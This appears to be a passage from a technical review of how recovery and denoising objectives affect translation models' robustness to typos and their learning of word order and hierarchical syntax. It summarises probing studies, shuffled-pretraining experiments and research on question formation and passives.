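How a model splits words may have a small effect on its robustness. Tower splits each Korean word into more than six pieces on average, so a typo leaves more of the sequence intact than it does in NLLB. But when letters were swapped in Korean, Tower lost 26.2 points and NLLB lost 22.9. Even GPT-3.5 lost 20.9, so its robustness in European languages doesn't extend to Korean.

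Training data is a more likely explanation. Large web collections contain many misspelt sentences with correct translations, so models trained on them learn from noisy inputs even if nobody planned it. If this is what makes the large models robust, their robustness isn't evidence that training on corrupted inputs is unnecessary, because enough real text can provide the corruption, with more natural errors than a program would make. It would still be evidence that recovery losses are not needed, because the model learns from such pairs through the ordinary translation loss.

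Denoising may also explain part of NLLB's advantage over OPUS and M2M, if the released models were trained with it. None of the open models used techniques designed for robustness, but Baziotis and colleagues list the NLLB project among those that trained translation and denoising together to make use of unlabelled text. GPT-3.5's training data and methods are unknown.

Baziotis and colleagues trained models that could help settle this. At each size, they trained one model with a denoising loss and another on back-translations of the same text. They also tested both on FLORES, the sentences to which Peters and Martins added typos, but used only the clean version. Translating the misspelt version with these models would show whether denoising protects against typos, which were not part of the training noise, and whether that protection grows or shrinks with scale. A third model, trained to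 translate from masked inputs without a denoising loss, would show how much of the protection comes from the corruption alone.

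## What recovery objectives teach about word order and structure

A sentence can be hard to translate even when it has no errors and no unfamiliar words, because its grammatical structure is new to the model. A recovery loss might help, since putting a displaced word back where it belongs takes some knowledge of grammar. Using probing, Zhang and colleagues report that BLISS's encoder captures more linguistic knowledge than a plain one.

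### Probing BLISS's encoder

To probe an encoder, researchers freeze its weights, run sentences through it and train a small classifier on the resulting vectors to predict a property of each sentence, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the vectors contain that information, but the decoder may not use it. The classifier also learns from its own training examples, so part of its accuracy may have little to do with the encoder.

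Zhang and colleagues probed the encoders of two English-German models, one plain and one trained with BLISS. They averaged the top-layer vectors of each sentence into one and trained a classifier with 256 hidden units for each of ten standard tests. One of the tests concerns the syntax tree, a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The table shows accuracy in percent.

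| What the classifier predicts | Plain | BLISS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 93.1 | 94.0 | +0.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 42.7 | 41.9 | −0.8 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 41.7 | 44.0 | +2.3 |
| Top-level phrases of the sentence | 73.5 | 75.3 | +1.8 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 69.3 | 71.8 | +2.5 |
| Tense of the main verb | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 |
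| Singular or plural subject | 77.3 | 78.4 | +1.1 |
| Singular or plural object | 75.0 | 75.2 | +0.2 |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 50.4 | 50.6 | +0.2 |
| Whether two clauses are in reverse order | 62.2 | 63.3 | +1.1 |

The plain encoder averages 66.2 and BLISS averages 67.2. The paper's text gives 65.1 and 66.2, which don't match its table, but the gap is about one point either way.

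The largest gain is in detecting swapped words, which closely resemble the shuffled words in BLISS's training data. This gain is unsurprising because the plain encoder wasn't trained on shuffled words. BLISS's training data also contains replaced words, yet neither encoder does much better than guessing (50%) at detecting a replaced noun or verb. The test uses plausible replacements, which are harder to spot than BLISS's random ones.

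As with Token Drop's detection loss, a higher detection score suggests that the encoder keeps some trace of a swap, but not that the model can repair it.

Zhang and colleagues didn't probe an encoder trained on the same corrupted sentences without the recovery losses. Those sentences contain shuffled words, and the translation loss alone might have trained the encoder to detect them.

### Position prediction as a main objective

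In BLISS, position embeddings make position prediction easy for most words. *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy* (2022) removes this shortcut and makes position prediction the main task for images. The model receives the patches of an image without their positions and has to predict where each one belongs. When all the patches were visible, the models placed them almost perfectly. With 75% of the patches masked, accuracy fell but remained decent. The method takes less time and memory per training step than ordinary supervised training, and usually less than restoring the content of masked patches.

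Predicting relative position may suit natural images better than text. A patch of sky nearly always belongs above a patch of grass, but "Anna" and "Ben" fit equally well on either side of "called". *Relative Position Prediction as Pre-training for Text Encoders* (2022) nevertheless reports notable gains over both masked and next-token pretraining. Its models were trained for only four hours on a single graphics processor, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist with longer training.

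*StructBERT* (2019) combines the two approaches. It keeps BERT's masked-token loss and adds two structural tasks, one on word order and one on sentence order. For the word task, the program shuffles short runs of tokens, and the model predicts the original token at each position. This is the same as BLISS's token recovery if we take BLISS's formula literally. The model set new records on several language-understanding benchmarks, but it was trained on both structural tasks, so the results don't show how much the word task contributed.

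### Pretraining on shuffled text

If learning to restore word order were important for these benchmarks, models pretrained only on shuffled text should do badly on them. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this with RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT. They shuffled the words of every sentence in the pretraining text so that no word kept its position. They trained the model to predict masked tokens but not to restore the order, then fine-tuned it on normal text.

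The table compares this model with an ordinary one and three baselines. The task in QNLI is to determine whether a sentence answers a question, in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and in PAWS whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

| Pretraining | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 89.1% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
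| Normal text, no position embeddings | 77.6% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 66.9% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| None | 62.2% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

The model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower than the one pretrained on normal text, on average, on tasks measured by accuracy. It scored much higher than the model pretrained on randomly drawn words, so most of the benefit came from learning which words occur together. The model pretrained on shuffled sentences could learn the necessary word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy fell noticeably on all but two of the tasks.

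A translation model has even more opportunity to learn word order from its main task, because most of its training sentences are in normal order even under BLISS. An extra loss for word order may therefore add little to what the model already learns.

#### The same ten probes

Sinha and colleagues also ran the ten probes later used in the BLISS study. Their classifiers and models were different, so only the pattern of results is comparable.

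| What the classifier predicts | Normal text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 31.8 | 64.0 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 36.0 | 40.2 |
| Top-level phrases | 78.3 | 70.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 81.8 | 58.4 |
| Whether two clauses are in reverse order | 70.9 | 57.0 |
| Average of all ten | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The model pretrained on shuffled sentences scores slightly higher on average across these probes than the one pretrained on normal text, so the average is a poor measure of how much grammar an encoder has learned. The result also makes BLISS's second-largest gain, on tree depth, weaker evidence that it learned grammar, because a model can get better at predicting tree depth without seeing a sentence in order during pretraining.

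The swapped-word probe responds to word order, but it's also the probe closest to BLISS's training noise. The remaining evidence is BLISS's gains of 1.8 points on top-level phrases and 1.1 on reversed clauses. These could easily be chance, because they are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs of the model pretrained on normal text, which was 4.1 points on the first probe and 2.5 on the second.

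Probes with a trained classifier can also overstate what an encoder has learned. In another test, classifiers identified the word that each word depends on grammatically. They were correct for 80% of words with the normal model and 74% with the one pretrained on randomly drawn words. The second model can't have learned anything about grammar from such text, so the classifier must have learned much of the task itself.

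Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by having the language model choose between a singular and a plural verb without a classifier. In sentences with at least one other noun between the subject and the verb, the normal model chose correctly 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is much larger than on most of the benchmarks.

#### How much order survives the shuffling

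Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that shuffling had left some information about word order. They trained a classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, its accuracy was 80% for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position embeddings.

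Part of the explanation is that the program shuffled whole words before splitting them into fragments. The fragments of a rare word such as "drawbridge" therefore stayed together and in order, and the model learned from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled fragments instead of whole words, small models learned a little about position, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words.

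They also tested the large models on harder tasks. One was to decide who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The names alone give no clue, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such two-option puzzles, accuracy fell from 62.9% with normal pretraining to 55.7% with shuffled pretraining. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. The average gap on the more context-dependent tasks was 8.1 points, and fine-tuning on normal text did not close it.

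Word order matters for some tasks, but training a model to restore it may not help with the sentences where it matters most. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put shuffled words into their most probable order. This removed most or all of the damage that shuffling did on the GLUE benchmark, so for these tasks the words usually give enough information about their order. But if someone shuffles "Ben called Anna", you can't tell from the words who called whom. Position prediction trains an encoder to find the likely order, so it can't recover the actual one when several are equally likely.

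### Two rules that fit the same examples

We can test what a model has learned about structure more directly by seeing which rule it applies to a new kind of sentence. Suppose we train a model to turn statements into questions, with examples such as "My zebras have amused some walrus who has waited", which becomes "Have my zebras amused some walrus who has waited?" Two rules would fit these examples. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "have" or "hasn't") to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

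If the linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions always agree in training, the examples don't determine which one the model learns. The rules disagree on the test sentence "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten." The linear rule gives "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?" The hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?"

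Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Coloring the Blank Slate* to compare encoder-decoder models with and without denoising pretraining. Half of their 100,000 training examples were sentences to copy unchanged. These included sentences like the one about the unicorn, so the models had seen the structure but never its question form. A second task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, where the linear rule moves the second noun to the front and the hierarchical rule moves the object. The table shows how often each model moved the right word in the English test sentences.

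| Model | Pretraining | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer Transformer | None | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | Restoring masked spans | 87% | 100% |
| mT5 | The same, in many languages | 99% | 100% |
| BART | Restoring whole passages | 96% | 100% |
| mBART | The same, in many languages | 59% | 80% |

All the models did well on familiar structures. On new structures, the Transformer without pretraining nearly always followed the linear rule, while the pretrained models mostly followed the hierarchical one.

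The pretrained models are also much larger. To check whether size was the reason, Mueller and colleagues reset the models' weights to random values and trained them on the same examples. The reset models followed neither rule consistently and, at their best, moved the right auxiliary in 40% to 50% of the English questions, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

mT5 probably learned sentence structure more generally during pretraining and then applied it to the new task, rather than learning the hierarchical rule from direct examples. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences of its English training text for statements next to matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. They estimate that all of the model's pretraining included about two pairs that only the hierarchical rule could produce.

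When mT5 learned passives from English examples only, it could find the object in a German sentence and move it to the front. But it then followed the English steps, inserting "was" and "by" and leaving the verb where it was. It seems to have learned to identify the parts of a sentence and then a procedure for rearranging them, without connecting that procedure to the German passive.

### The objective or the text?

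These results don't show that the pretrained models learned structure from denoising in particular, because they also trained on a great deal of text, up to a trillion tokens for mT5. A proper control would be a model trained on the same text with a different objective. T5 and BART have different denoising objectives, but their data and settings also differ, and Mueller and colleagues say they can't attribute the difference in results to the objective.

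Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, kept T5's denoising objective and changed the pretraining text. They pretrained small models from scratch, then trained them all in the same way to form questions. The table shows how often the models moved the right auxiliary in sentences with the new structure.

| Pretraining text | Words | Right auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
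| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web pages | 100 million | 67% |

Models pretrained with the same objective score anywhere from 20% to 73%. Pretraining on Wikipedia took about a billion words to bring the score above 50%, about 200 times as much text as the transcripts of speech to children. More text did not always help. But each model was pretrained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

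Mueller and Linzen suggest that simple language helps because the same words recur in many contexts and short sentences have a clear structure. Speech to children also contains many questions, which may help with this task. The models trained on speech to children and those trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia or web pages all scored at least 98% on passives.

The number of layers also matters. In models trained on about 34 billion words of web text, removing layers hurt the formation of questions and passives more than making the layers narrower did. One possible reason is that each layer can combine the phrases found by the layer below into larger ones. Mueller and Linzen cite evidence that, on some tasks, Transformers' internal organisation becomes more tree-like during training, and that how tree-like it becomes predicts compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations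 of familiar parts. That evidence comes from fairly small models trained on artificial data, so it is only a weak guide to whether a recovery loss would help.

### The same examples with different objectives

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained every model from scratch on the same examples, changing only the objective and, where necessary, the architecture. The five tasks included forming questions in English and German, making sentences passive and changing their tense.

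A language model reads the input x and the output y as one sequence and has to predict every token of both:

L = −Σ log P(x_i|x_1, ..., x_(i−1)) − Σ log P(y_j|x, y_1, ..., y_(j−1))

The first sum is an extra loss on the input, much like a recovery loss with a weight of 1, except that the input is uncorrupted. The second is the ordinary supervised loss, the only loss the encoder-decoder models had.

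All the models did well on familiar structures, with one slight exception, but only the language models did well on the new structures in all five tasks. The language models averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, and reached 100% in some of the five training runs. On the new structures, the encoder-decoder models did well only on tense, and Ahuja and colleagues suspect that these models may not have learned the hierarchical rule even for tense.

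The closest thing to a controlled test of the input loss compares the language model with a model that reads the same sequence in the same way but has a loss only on the output. On English questions, the output-only model averaged at most 60% at any size tested, while the language model averaged 76%. On German questions and passives, the output-only model did about as well as the language model in some configurations. An input loss can therefore help a model choose the right rule, but it isn't always necessary.

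The encoder-decoder models also had to write out whole sentences, because half of their examples were sentences to copy. But a model can copy a sentence it sees without learning the sentence's structure, while a language model has to predict each word before seeing it. This fits the theoretical advantage of predicting hidden inputs over reconstructing visible ones.

Token recovery may not help in the same way. One of the other objectives, filling in masked auxiliaries in the question, often failed on new structures, and masking random tokens gave poor results even on familiar ones. Neither test involved an encoder-decoder model that restores its source sentence while learning the main task. Adding BLISS's losses to the encoder-decoder models in this experiment would show whether they favour the hierarchical rule, with no extra text to confuse the result.

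#### Why variety in the examples matters

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language models learn the hierarchical rule because it is part of the simplest explanation of whole sentences. They tested this on a task where the verb has to agree with its subject, by writing grammars for each rule and calculating how probable each grammar is given the data:

log P(grammar|data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data|grammar) + constant

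The first term is higher for grammars with fewer rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar scores −367 − 639 = −1,006 and the linear one scores −619 − 616 = −1,235. The linear grammar fits slightly better but needs many more rules. With only 12 types, a grammar that allows any word to follow any other scores highest, at −172, compared with −203 for the hierarchical one.

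Language models trained on 50,000 sentences of the 120 types chose the right verb in nearly 100% of the new structures. Those trained on the same number of sentences of only 12 types chose it about half the time. The objective and the amount of text were the same, so the difference came from the variety of the sentences. Variety may also explain why corpora of similar size gave such different results in Mueller and Linzen's experiments.

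However, language models don't favour every feature of natural grammar. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained models on nine languages and on altered versions with unnatural word orders, such as swapping every pair of neighbouring tokens. It concludes that the models don't distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models learn such altered languages more easily and become less sensitive to structure. These alterations follow fixed rules that a model can learn, unlike the random shuffling in BLISS.

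A model can also contain the right rule without applying it. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model partway through training, when it formed only 30% of the new questions correctly, and switched off selected attention heads. Switching off one set left a smaller network that formed every question correctly, while switching off another left a network that always followed the linear rule. Both networks remained in the model for most of its training. When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that only the hierarchical rule could explain, the linear network never formed. The full model then handled the new structure perfectly after a few thousand training steps, with no change to its objective.
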